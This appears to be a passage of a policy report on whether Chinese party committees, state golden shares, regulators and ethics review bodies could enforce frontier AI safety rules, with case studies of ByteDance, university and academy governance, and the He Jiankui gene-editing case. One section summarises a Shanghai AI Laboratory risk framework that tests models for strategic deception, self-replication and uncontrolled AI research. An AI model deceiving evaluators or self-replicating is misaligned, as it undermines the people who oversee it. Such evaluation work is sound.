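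Data on legal violations are also limited because they include only the violations that the authorities found and punished. If a party organisation gives a company better connections, officials may inspect it less often or settle problems quietly. The company's official record would then improve even if its conduct did not. For AI safety, this would be worse than no effect, because regulators would see fewer problems while the models remained just as dangerous.

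Working hours are a simpler test of how well party organisations fulfil their duty to supervise a firm's compliance with the law. Nearly all of the largest private firms had a party organisation by 2020, yet many technology companies expected staff to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published ten model cases on overtime, and used one of them to make clear that this schedule seriously violated labour law.

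Party organisations may have helped individual employees in ways that no court record shows. But they did not stop a widespread practice that every employee could see, even though the relevant law had been in force since 1995. According to Zeng, the party often tolerates exploitation of workers at private firms because it values the firms' contribution to the economy, and tends to intervene when public anger threatens stability. A company's party secretary would have little reason to be stricter than the party officials above him.

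Dangerous AI capabilities would be harder to notice than long working hours, because a firm's engineers might be the only people who knew of them. Local officials who relied on an AI company for growth might also be reluctant to ask about them.

### How far private firms differ from state firms

Scholars disagree about how much ownership matters. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to the state's influence over a Chinese company, because large private firms, like state firms, benefit from subsidies and close relations with officials and help carry out the state's policies. At 95 of the 100 largest private firms, the founder or controller was a current or former member of a party or state body, such as a people's congress. Zeng agrees that the size of the state's shareholding is an unreliable measure, because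 the party also controls the legislature, the courts and the administration.

In a report to the US Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2021) similarly described control of Chinese firms as "often blurry". It added that requiring firms to form a party organisation effectively offers the party "a seat at the table". The Guangdong cases give little support to the second claim, because at CVTE and NetEase the party organisation has no seat on the board, and its members in management hold their jobs as company employees.

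Milhaupt and Zheng's argument is stronger because it rests on officials' leverage over founders, which does not depend on party committees. According to Zaagman, Wang Xiaochuan, who then ran the search company Sogou and later founded the AI company Baichuan, expected in 2018 that the state would ask technology companies either to set up a party committee or to accept state investors. He saw both as ways of fusing business with the state, although a state investor can gain voting rights that a party committee lacks.

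Two other studies begin with the party's own methods. Yan Xiaojun and Huang Jie's *Navigating Unknown Waters* (2017) treats the private sector as unfamiliar territory for the party. Daniel Koss's *Party Building as Institutional Bricolage* (2021) compares party building there to bricolage, or making something new from whatever is at hand. This improvisation helps explain why the results vary so much. CVTE combined party discipline with risk control, NetEase has a patrol team for content, and Tencent made senior managers into party secretaries. None had to follow a detailed national model like the one for state firms.

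The variety also makes a single scale from "private" to "state-controlled" misleading. Sweden's defence research agency, FOI (2025), examined three dimensions of the party's influence over businesses: ownership, the presence of party organisations and political signalling. A company can rank high on one and low on another. NetEase, for instance, has 22 party branches, but no member of the party committee sits on its board.

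CSIS's *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms* says that private and state firms still differ in important ways, although new rules threaten private firms' independence. In *Dual public and private governance of companies in China*, Huang and Yeung (2026) call the effect of party organisations on how companies are run "poorly understood".

Much of the disagreement comes from asking about different kinds of influence. Milhaupt and Zheng are persuasive about large, public demands. If China's leaders told every AI company to stop selling a certain product, most founders would probably obey within days, whatever their party committees thought. But a safety rule also needs someone to keep checking that a company tests properly and reports the results honestly. Fear of the authorities is less useful for this, because founders may expect that nobody will find out if they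 skip tests or misreport results.

NetEase's party committee also cannot replace Ding the way the state, as an owner, could replace the head of the chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup. In April 2018 Unigroup's head, Zhao Weiguo, gave up his posts at several important subsidiaries. Zaagman reports that the company's party secretary took Zhao's seat on the board of the parent company, Tsinghua Holdings, which belonged to Tsinghua University, a state institution. If the secretary of NetEase's committee thought a new model was too dangerous to release and Ding disagreed, the secretary could still report the matter to a regulator with the legal power to stop the release, but would risk losing a job as vice president.

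## ByteDance: regulators, a state shareholder and a party committee

ByteDance is the Beijing company behind TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin and the news app Jinri Toutiao. It also develops the AI chatbot Doubao and the models behind it. ByteDance's party secretary joined the board of the company's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, together with an official from the Cyberspace Administration. By contrast, no party committee member sits on the board at NetEase or CVTE.

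The party and the state have three channels of influence over ByteDance. Regulators can fine it or close its apps. A state-backed shareholder has special rights in one subsidiary. The party committee does party work among the staff. Critics often treat the three as one. *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024), a Jamestown Foundation brief, argues for example that ByteDance has "no practical means, legal or otherwise," to resist party pressure. That may be true, but anyone who wants ByteDance to follow a new safety rule needs to know which channel has made it change its conduct before.

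### The closure of Neihan Duanzi in 2018

ByteDance's Toutiao app uses algorithms to choose news, videos and blog posts for each user. It gained 40 million users in 2017, bringing its total to 120 million. Late that year Beijing's internet regulator accused it of "spreading pornographic and vulgar information". ByteDance closed more than 1,000 accounts, displayed Xi's slogans more prominently in the app and in January 2018 began hiring 2,000 content reviewers, according to China Digital Times' *Pass Down Red Genes* (2020).

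On 29 March 2018 the state broadcaster CCTV criticised advertisements on Toutiao. Beijing's commercial regulators fined the company 944,000 yuan, about $150,000, for deceptive advertising, according to CGTN's *Toutiao CEO apologizes for vulgar content found on its jokes app*. On 4 April the national media regulator announced "rectification measures" for Toutiao and for Kuaishou, a rival video company. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance also had to withdraw Toutiao from app stores for three weeks, although existing users could keep using it.

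On 10 April the media regulator ordered ByteDance to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and silly videos. In a brief notice, the regulator said the app's vulgar content had "caused strong dislike among internet users", according to a *New York Times* report quoted by China Digital Times.

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder and its chief executive at the time, published an apology at about 4 a.m. the next day. He wrote that he had not slept since the notice arrived the previous afternoon, and that Neihan Duanzi would close permanently. He took personal responsibility and blamed the company's weak grasp of the "four consciousnesses", a slogan of Xi's about loyalty to the party leadership. China Media Project, which translated most of the letter, compared it to a *jiantao*, a self-criticism that people in political trouble write for those in power.

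Zhang Yiming's promises included:

- strengthening party building and teaching all staff about the four consciousnesses, "socialist core values", the party's guidance of public opinion, and the law;
- including social responsibility in the assessment of each business unit;
- distributing more material from official media;
- strengthening the responsibility of the editor-in-chief and correcting flaws in automated content review;
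- expanding the team of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 people.

Only the last promise included a number. Some of the growth in reviewers had begun before the closure, with the January recruitment. The promise on party building was about educating staff and gave the party committee no new power to block a product. The promise about the editor-in-chief may have strengthened the party's position more, because ByteDance's editor-in-chief was also its party secretary.

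### Zhang Fuping and the party committee

ByteDance formed its first party branch in October 2014 and its party committee in April 2017, according to a party newspaper cited in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson, 2023). The committee had branches in content review and operations, public affairs and technical support. Some party members therefore worked close to content decisions a year before the regulator closed Neihan Duanzi.

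The party secretary, Zhang Fuping, joined Toutiao as deputy chief editor in 2016 and became chief editor in 2017. He began appearing in public as party secretary after the authorities acted against the company in March 2018. That April he chaired a study session on a recent speech by Xi about the internet. Zhang Yiming, who had apologised less than three weeks earlier, and other senior managers gave talks. Zhang Fuping told the meeting that a technology company "with a media nature" had to put political guidance and responsibility first, according to an *Economic Daily* report translated in China Media Project's *Tech Firms Tilt Toward the Party* (2018).

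The session suggests top managers took the committee seriously, or at least wanted the newspaper to report that they did, but it is not evidence that the committee decided anything.

Much of the committee's other documented work was ceremonial. The committee ran a campaign to "Pass Down Red Genes" and another to find the descendants of revolutionary martyrs, and the company received a plaque for innovative party building. Zhang Fuping also represented ByteDance in its dealings with the security services. In November 2017 he attended the signing of a cooperation agreement between Toutiao and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. In September 2018 he announced that Douyin would work with the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau. He may have done both as chief editor rather than on the committee's behalf, since a media company's agreement with the police would normally involve a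 senior executive.

The party organisation seems to have gained a more substantial role in 2020. According to Johnson, the Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration got ByteDance to set up an "internet content security committee" and a group to study public opinion. Party members were to act as "gatekeepers", overseeing editing, technology, products, marketing and other work. The Beijing office also called for one person to be party secretary, editor-in-chief and vice president.

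On paper, the gatekeepers' role goes well beyond that of NetEase's patrol team, which only makes suggestions. A gatekeeper who oversees technology could in principle question how an algorithm or AI model works. But it is unclear whether ByteDance's gatekeepers ever stopped a product, and it was a regulator that asked for them.

The Beijing Internet Association, which guides party building at the city's internet companies, once had web pages about party activities inside ByteDance. *TikTok, ByteDance, and their ties to the Chinese Communist Party* (Lee, Luttrell and colleagues, 2023), a submission to an Australian Senate committee, reports that those pages are no longer on the association's site. Johnson co-wrote the submission, so it is not independent support for his own report. Both works are highly critical of ByteDance, yet they draw on party publications whose editors wanted to make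 party committees look active.

### How the state got its golden share

A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries special rights. Margaret Thatcher's government used such shares in the 1980s to keep a veto in privatised British industries. China has had a similar tool since 2013, according to *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025). Chinese officials call these holdings "special management shares". In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content. The next year, new rules required certain online news providers to accept investment from state-linked bodies.

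On 30 April 2021 ByteDance sold 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary to a company with three state owners. Bloomberg's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) identified them as a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration; the investment arm of Beijing's city government; and China Media Group, the national broadcaster that runs CCTV. Criticism from CCTV had helped set off the 2018 episode.

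The buyers paid 2 million yuan, which would value the whole subsidiary at only 200 million yuan (about $30 million), even though it held licences for Douyin and Toutiao. They evidently wanted the rights that came with the shares rather than the profits.

The Information first reported the sale that August. Many observers linked it to the government's campaign against large technology companies, which had begun in late 2020, but a source told Reuters (2021) that ByteDance had agreed to the stake in late 2019.

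Shouzi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, gave ByteDance's explanation in a letter to US senators, saying that the state's purchase of a stake was "necessary for the purpose of obtaining a news license" for Douyin, Toutiao and other apps in China. Reuters' source similarly said that officials had implied a stake would help. Toutiao and three other news apps all received licences within two years of agreeing to a state stake. The state therefore seems to have become a shareholder because regulators controlled a licence that ByteDance needed.

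ByteDance still had some room to bargain. According to Bloomberg's source, it persuaded the government to invest in the Chinese subsidiary instead of the Cayman Islands parent company, which owns TikTok.

### The rights attached to the share

The new shareholder chose Wu Shugang as its director. Wu had headed the division of the Cyberspace Administration that supervised online commentary. *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times, describes the director's powers, based on documents the *Financial Times* obtained. The table separates these powers from others that outsiders have inferred or might infer.

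| Power | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hold one of the subsidiary's three board seats | Documented |
| Vote on strategy, investment, mergers, the use of profits, and the top three executives and their pay | Documented, but the other two directors can outvote the state's director on some issues |
| Approve or refuse the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief | Documented |
| Chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair | Documented |
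| Call a board meeting at any time | Documented |
| Inspect or change the recommendation algorithms | Inferred from the powers over content |
| Direct TikTok or the parent company | Inferred; ByteDance denies it |
| Stop the training or release of an AI model | Inferred from the vote on strategy and the powers over content |

Under the clause quoted by the *Financial Times*, appointing or dismissing an editor-in-chief "requires approval" from the state's director, Wu. The *Financial Times* described this more broadly, as a right to appoint the editor-in-chief. Wu could reject a candidate, but ByteDance could choose whom to put forward. His power to block a dismissal may matter more, because he could protect an editor-in-chief whom ByteDance's managers wanted to remove for being too strict.

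Johnson reports that Zhang Fuping, the party secretary, joined the three-person board in the same month as Wu, the regulator's official. Together they would have two of the three votes, so the company's directors might not outvote Wu. But Zhang was also a company executive, and there is no public record of how he voted.

Wu may have made little use of these powers. One anonymous source told Reuters in 2021 that he had an office at ByteDance but rarely attended meetings, and that the company usually dealt with the Cyberspace Administration directly. This account is plausible because the regulator could already order ByteDance to remove a video, so it had little need to raise the matter at a board meeting.

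ByteDance has consistently described the stake as limited to China. In 2021 it said the subsidiary was involved in only some of its video and information platforms for the Chinese market. It later said the subsidiary had no "ownership, visibility or input" in ByteDance's global operations. In 2022 it removed "ByteDance" from the subsidiary's name, which became Beijing Douyin Information Service. Two people briefed on the change told the *Financial Times* that executives wanted to distance Wu and the Chinese business from the company's global products.

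At a congressional hearing in March 2023, a lawmaker asked Chew whether the party owned a golden share in ByteDance that gave it control of a board seat. Chew said this was not correct and that the party had no voting rights in ByteDance, Business Insider reported. His answer fits the Cayman Islands parent but leaves out the Chinese subsidiary. ByteDance made about 80% of its revenue in China at the time, according to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

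The state took a similar stake in Alibaba's media business. On 4 January 2023 an investment vehicle backed by the Cyberspace Administration bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. The South China Morning Post's *China’s government to take ‘golden shares’ in Alibaba, Tencent* reported that other state firms, including China Mobile, also backed the vehicle. People involved said the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's streaming service Youku and its browser UCWeb. The subsidiary gained a director named Zhou Mo, which is also the name of a mid-level official at the Cyberspace Administration. No charter like ByteDance's has become public, so any veto over Alibaba's content or investments is an inference. Sayari (2026) uses Alibaba as a case study and argues that golden shares can lead to control over major investment decisions, but this is a claim about golden shares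 in general.

### Informal pressure on founders

Regulators often put pressure on a company without issuing a formal penalty. They summon its managers to an interview, point out a problem and tell them to correct it. Officials held 1,998 such interviews in the first 500 days after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, or about four a day. In 2024 they held 11,159, about 30 a day, according to von Carnap. Officials also remind executives of political limits in confidential "tea chats", which outsiders cannot count.

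Founders have strong reasons to respond to the authorities, even without prompting from a party secretary. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. The authorities soon halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and Ma disappeared from public view for three months.

The effect of such pressure on Zhang Yiming after 2018 is less clear. He announced in May 2021 that he would step down as chief executive, a month after the state bought its stake. An analyst told Bloomberg that the stake gave "new context" to the decision. But if ByteDance had already agreed to the sale in 2019, the timing is weak evidence of his reasons.

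Zhang Yiming's share dealings are also hard to interpret. Johnson writes that he gave up all his shares in Douyin after years of party pressure. The China Project reports that in January 2023 he pledged his 99% stake in a Douyin company to another company in the group, which revived rumours of a stock market listing. Either political pressure or preparation for a listing might explain the pledge.

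### Which channel changed ByteDance's conduct

Regulators clearly forced ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi. They are also the most likely cause of the growth in content review, since ByteDance began hiring reviewers after criticism in late 2017 and promised thousands more within a day of the closure order. The party committee had existed for a year by then and had a branch in the review department, but the company still got into trouble with regulators.

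Regulators also gave later orders directly to the company. In December 2022, after protests against China's Covid restrictions, the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance at a meeting to add staff to its censorship teams, according to insiders who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

On this evidence, ByteDance complied mainly because it feared regulators, and the party committee helped carry out decisions that the authorities or frightened managers had already made. The committee taught staff the approved language, publicised the company's loyalty and supplied people for the new oversight bodies. Even its larger role in 2020 came from the Cyberspace Administration. The content safety committee in the 2021 charter may be the one the regulator had requested the year before. If so, the golden share mainly gave an existing arrangement a legal basis.

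The party committee plausibly also had influence of its own. Regulators often give vague instructions and cannot check every video, so someone at ByteDance has to decide whether a joke is too vulgar or whether a news feed has enough "positive energy", the party's term for uplifting and loyal content. As chief editor, Zhang Fuping could set the standard for thousands of reviewers before a regulator saw the result. He said he wanted to bring the correct political direction into "every business and product line".

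*“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Ma, 2024) supports part of this argument. It finds that local party bodies can use party organisations in internet companies to influence content moderation and the choice of managers. These local bodies have no clearly defined powers, and companies have no legal way to hold them to account. Such influence would leave less evidence than a fine.

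But a chief editor outside the party would also have had to satisfy the regulators. To show that Zhang Fuping's party post made a difference, one would need an example of the committee demanding more than regulators had asked for, or overruling managers who disagreed. No such example is public, but web pages about the committee have disappeared, so the lack of one is only moderate evidence that none exists. Meg Rithmire, who studies Chinese business at Harvard, told The China Project that nobody knows systematically how party organisations influence firms' decisions.

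Sometimes the influence of regulators cannot be separated from that of party committees. In February 2020, at the start of the Covid epidemic, the Cyberspace Administration placed ByteDance under "special supervision", while a party committee for Wuhan's internet industry called for action against misinformation and criticism of the government. By the end of the month, ByteDance's apps had channels for official news about the epidemic. Either demand might have been enough to prompt this, and managers had no reason to record which one they were obeying.

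The Cyberspace Administration is a party body, so its orders to ByteDance are an exercise of party power even if no party member at the company is involved. Much of the evidence that "the party controls ByteDance" is of this kind and shows little about the company's own party committee.

### ByteDance's AI models in 2025 and 2026

The golden share was still in place in May 2025, when von Carnap listed ByteDance's subsidiary among the confirmed cases. Meanwhile, AI had become central to the company. In January 2026, chief executive Liang Rubo told a staff meeting that the Doubao assistant, called Dola abroad, was the peak ByteDance wanted to climb that year (Sun 2026).

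ByteDance develops its models in a division called Seed and its AI products in one called Flow. In 2025 both were separate from the older business units and reported directly to the founders, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*. The party committee's best-documented influence was in content review at Toutiao and Douyin. A party secretary with authority over content review would not automatically have authority over the engineers at Seed.

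In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created an AI data and safety department with the same rank as Seed, Flow and Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department mostly works on finding, generating, cleaning and checking the quality of training data. That could help keep dangerous material out of a model, but it is different from testing whether a finished model can help someone build a weapon.

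There is no public evidence that ByteDance's party committee or the state's director has reviewed a decision to train or release a model. The content safety committee, like NetEase's patrol team, could most easily extend its work to checking a chatbot's answers.

For frontier safety rules, the board seat might be more useful as a source of information. A regulator outside the company may learn about a model only when ByteDance reports or releases it. The state's director can call a board meeting and ask about investment plans much earlier, though it is unclear whether he could demand test results or would understand them. His rights apply to only one subsidiary, so if another ByteDance company owned the model, the Cyberspace Administration would have to rely on its ordinary regulatory powers to delay the release.

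## Universities and AI institutes: party committees over researchers

In a Chinese public university, the party committee is the highest decision-making body and the president works under it. A private company's party committee has less power because it cannot remove the founder. Many of China's AI researchers work in public universities or in state-backed institutes, and the party's formal authority varies widely among the institutes.

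### The president under the party committee

State-run universities in mainland China follow the "presidential responsibility system under the leadership of the party committee". The party introduced this system after suppressing the Tiananmen protests in 1989, according to *Solving Agency Problems in Chinese Universities* (Kaiser, 2026), which draws on a survey and interviews with 25 scholars.

The current rules are in the Central Committee's *中国共产党普通高等学校基层组织工作条例* (2021) ("Regulations on the party's basic-level organisations in regular higher education institutions"). Under Article 3, the party committee leads all the university's work and supports the president in running it. Its members discuss and decide major questions together. The 2010 version called the committee's leadership "unified" rather than "full", but divided the work in the same way.

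The table combines the 2021 regulations with the president's powers under the Higher Education Law.

| Matter | Party committee | President |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and major research decisions | Discusses and decides | Drafts plans and carries out decisions |
| Heads of colleges and departments | Chooses them | Proposes candidates and makes the formal appointment |
| Money | Decides on large sums, as major matters | Drafts and carries out the annual budget |
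| Academic staff | Sets personnel policy; lower party organisations vet staff politically | Hires and dismisses |
| Party discipline | Leads, alongside a discipline commission | No separate power |

The regulations have no specific clause on research grants. Much grant money comes from outside funders such as the National Natural Science Foundation, and the lead researcher normally decides how to spend it within the grant's rules. A party committee would therefore rarely examine what a professor does with a modest grant, although it could refuse to build a large computing cluster.

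A university's administrative and party leaderships overlap heavily. The president and vice-presidents who are party members normally sit on the party committee's 7-to-11-member standing committee, and the president is often deputy party secretary. Kaiser thinks it misleading to describe presidents as merely enforcing the committee's decisions, because they also help make them. At 31 leading universities, including Tsinghua and Fudan, the party's Central Committee has the final say on who becomes president and party secretary.

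The party is also active at lower levels in universities than in most companies. A college's party organisation checks new teachers, courses and academic events for political problems, and staff party branches do the same for promotions. Under Article 9, a university can set up a branch inside a major project team or research platform, and should try to make respected academics branch secretaries. An AI laboratory could therefore have a party secretary who understands its experiments, but the same person might also be leading them.

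A university's discipline commission answers to both the university's party committee and a higher discipline commission. It can investigate party members and propose penalties, while the university, as employer, can dismiss any researcher.

### What university leaders want from research

These powers would help enforce a safety rule only if the party committee wanted to use them. Kaiser argues that the system works because party officials and academics often want the same things, such as prestige, funding and publications. Leaders pass targets for these down to the colleges. In 2019, for example, Tsinghua's party committee approved a new School of Vehicle and Mobility in a field the government had made a priority.

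A university party committee can quickly replace the head of a research unit after a disagreement, as the case of the sociologist Zhao Dingxin shows. Zhao, who headed a department at Zhejiang University, put quality ahead of the number of papers and grant applications. The education ministry then gave the department only a B+, which displeased senior administrators. In March 2024 the university's party committee removed Zhao as head, and he resigned his remaining posts after colleagues formed a working group without him. The reasons for the dispute are not entirely clear.

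An AI safety rule would compete with these targets. Xi has made AI a research priority, so a party committee that delayed a promising model would lose prestige and funding unless its superiors also judged it on safety. Under Article 36 of the 2021 regulations, party inspections and leaders' evaluations cover party building and ideological work, but the article does not list research safety.

Universities also have academic committees, which could in theory supply the expertise that party officials lack. On most matters they can only make recommendations, which need approval from the party committee or the administration. A survey of 88 universities that Kaiser cites found that about half of the committees' members were academics who also held administrative or party posts. But many respondents to Kaiser's own survey thought the committees represented academic interests adequately. Party control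 therefore does not necessarily suppress technical advice, at least when no one objects to it.

### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) runs more than 100 research institutes, including the Institute of Automation, which develops AI. Each is a separate legal entity, and a party group at headquarters oversees them all.

Party committees in these institutes used to have a weaker role. Under rules from the academy's Beijing party committee (中国科学院北京分院京区党委, 2009), an institute's party committee was a "political core" that supported the director but did not lead the director's work.

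That changed across the state sector after 2017, when the government issued guidance on the charters of central research institutes. State institutes then generally put the director under the party committee's leadership, according to Xu Qiang, Ding Shuai and Liu Zhengkun (2025), in *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* ("Improving the governance of China's research institutes with core ideas from business management"). This should apply to most CAS institutes, though they do not examine the academy's party committees separately. As in universities, people often hold both party and administrative posts. The party secretary of the academy's Institute of Oceanology, for instance, is also a deputy director, according to IOCAS's *Executive Board*.

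Xu and colleagues find that bodies that own research institutes tend either to leave them alone or to control them too tightly. They want the party committee to keep the final decision on major questions but take advice from a council, an academic committee and an evaluation committee. The evaluation committee might be the most useful of these for AI safety, because Xu and colleagues suggest it could include outside specialists.

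The academy's party group has set binding rules on personal conduct before. Its 2016 rules generally bar directors and party secretaries from holding posts in companies. With approval, they may hold posts in companies that the institute has invested in and whose main business involves national security or defence. Company registers can reveal breaches of these rules, but they would not reveal a skipped safety test.

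### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. It develops the Intern family of AI models. Its patents are filed through a legal entity, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Centre, which seems to be a public institution, the usual legal form for state research bodies. The laboratory appears to be funded mainly with public money, and it works with universities and companies on particular projects.

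The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory is Zhou Bowen, a former head of AI at the online retailer JD.com. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 report on Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes him as a prominent voice on severe AI risks, including loss of control. The laboratory mainly aims to support China's AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs, but it has also built the widely used model-evaluation platform OpenCompass and a safety benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

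If the laboratory is a public institution, party rules on how such institutions' leaders are chosen and supervised apply to it. Xinhua's *CPC releases rules on managing public institution leadership* (2022) lists the party's leadership among the rules' principles. A laboratory of this size will also have enough party members to need a party organisation. That organisation's decisions are not public, and its authority could range from full leadership, as in universities, to a supporting role like that of the older CAS committees.

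### The laboratory's frontier risk framework

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary and meant for any developer of advanced general-purpose models. Its steps are identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing the model, reducing the risks and assigning responsibility for them.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not accept. Together they create three zones:

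- In the green zone, the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory bases a model's zone on its abilities, where people will use it, and where a threat might come from, such as a malicious user or the model itself. For example, the same chemistry knowledge is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a few vetted scientists use.

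The laboratory applied the framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models in 2025 and found none in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updates the assessment and concentrates on five risks: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The five do not include biological and chemical risks, where the earlier result was least certain.

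No party body has a publicly known role in the framework. The red zone's response is strict, but a developer could ignore it without breaking any law. The same organisation can also set the thresholds, test the model and judge the result. A party committee with authority over the laboratory's management could adopt the red lines as its own decision, and managers who ignored them would then risk their posts. But if the model's own developers ran the tests, this would only add a penalty for reporting bad results.

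### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) looks less like a state body. It started in 2018 with support from the science ministry and Beijing's city government, and its partners included Peking University, Tsinghua, CAS, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It is legally a "private non-enterprise unit", a type of non-profit that registers with the civil affairs authorities.

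Non-state institutes mostly put the director under a council rather than a party committee. Civil servants may not sit on the council, according to Xu and colleagues. BAAI therefore has a strategic guidance committee, which discusses strategy, major resources and evaluation. This committee gives officials a way to influence BAAI's direction without running it. BAAI also has separate academic and evaluation committees.

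BAAI will have party members and should have a party organisation, but there is no public evidence that this organisation approves its research. Xu and colleagues advise newer types of research institution to form a party committee if eligible, which suggests that some have not. They also warn that council members at some of these institutions do not represent the funders, leaving insiders with too much power.

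BAAI's interest in safety seems to come largely from its scientists. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang among its senior figures who have expressed concern about extreme risks. BAAI has hosted talks between Chinese and foreign experts on catastrophic risks and runs its own evaluation platform, FlagEval. Like Shanghai AI Laboratory, it belongs to China's AI safety association. However, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) caution in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the quality of members' evaluations is sometimes unclear.

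### Ethics review committees

Since December 2023, national measures from the science ministry and nine other bodies have required many institutions to review the ethics of research before it begins. Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies that work in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee if their research involves sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the field, experts in ethics or law, and people from outside the institution. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

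Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, whom a government department convenes. Three of the seven categories on the list concern AI or closely related technology:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk.

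A general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon does not clearly fall under any of these. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures specifically for AI ethics, including fairness and whether people can control a system. The draft also proposed service centres that could review projects for organisations without their own committee.

The national measures make the institution responsible for its ethics committee and do not require the party committee to vote on projects. But the party committee at a university approves the university's basic rules and leads its academic bodies, so it can influence the ethics committee's membership, staff and funding.

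The party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) issued *关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见（试行）* ("Trial opinions on strengthening the governance of science and technology ethics") in 2022. Under this document, the party group leads ethics work across the academy, and a central ethics committee reports to it every year. Institutes that work on AI must have a review committee and register it. An institute without a registered committee may not carry out projects in sensitive areas.

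The party group also made ethics a focus of its party inspections, which send teams into institutes. Inspectors pass any problems to the central ethics committee, which has more relevant expertise. This is more promising than asking party officials to judge experiments themselves. The inspections give an institute's director a career reason to take the review committee seriously, because the inspectors answer to the body that oversees the institute's leadership.

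Inspectors can check a committee's records, but research that nobody submitted for review would not appear in them.

### The gene-edited babies at Southern University of Science and Technology

In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor at Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable the CCR5 gene and make the girls resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but doctors already had safer ways to prevent him from passing it on. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, which could have caused unintended genetic changes.

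Investigators from Guangdong province published a summary of their findings through Xinhua in January 2019. They found that He had organised the project privately since June 2016, raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision. From March 2017 he had used a forged ethics approval to recruit eight couples, one of which later dropped out. Other people had taken blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

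SUSTech said He had been on unpaid leave since February 2018, had worked off campus and had not told the university or his department about the project. The leave cannot fully explain why nobody there noticed, because recruitment started eleven months before it began. The news site STAT reported that project documents listed SUSTech, a Shenzhen science agency and the science ministry as funders. This conflicts with the investigators' finding about the project's funding. The documents may be unreliable, however, because the project had used one forgery before.

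Some people outside the university did know. In April 2018, He told the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello about a pregnancy, according to emails obtained by the Associated Press. Mello objected to the experiment but remained an adviser to one of He's companies until the news broke. The story became public after a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found an entry in China's clinical trial registry.

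No public evidence shows that SUSTech's party committee knew about the experiment. The investigators' summary did not cover what the committee knew or should have known. SUSTech is a public university, so the 2010 regulations already gave the committee leadership over the university's work, including research. The investigators promised to deal with the people and institutions responsible, but no university leader is publicly known to have lost a post over the case. Chen Shiyi remained president until 2020.

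SUSTech dismissed He on the day the findings appeared. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two collaborators and confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born. Guidelines from 2003 had prohibited such experiments but carried no criminal penalty.

The main changes that followed were national. In 2019 China's leaders approved a plan for a national science ethics committee. Since March 2021 the Criminal Law has punished implanting a gene-edited embryo with up to seven years in prison. The party and the government jointly issued opinions on science ethics in 2022, and the review measures came the next year. These changes gave specialists and prosecutors a larger role.

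### What the case means for AI research

The case is good evidence that a party committee can have formal authority over a university without knowing what individual researchers are doing. SUSTech's committee could help choose He Jiankui's superiors and shape the rules he worked under, but neither power helped it discover the project he hid. The university punished him as his employer, and so did a court, which did not need the committee's help.

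The SUSTech case is weaker evidence about how a committee would treat an order from above. Nobody had told SUSTech's committee to look for embryo editing, and its leaders faced no known career penalty for missing it. If members had expected to lose their posts over an unapproved experiment, they might have asked harder questions when a young professor with several companies went on leave. One case also cannot show how many dangerous projects other committees have quietly stopped, because those would not make the news.

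Officials also had good reason to punish He, because editing embryos brought China international criticism and little economic benefit. They might be more reluctant to act against a promising AI model.

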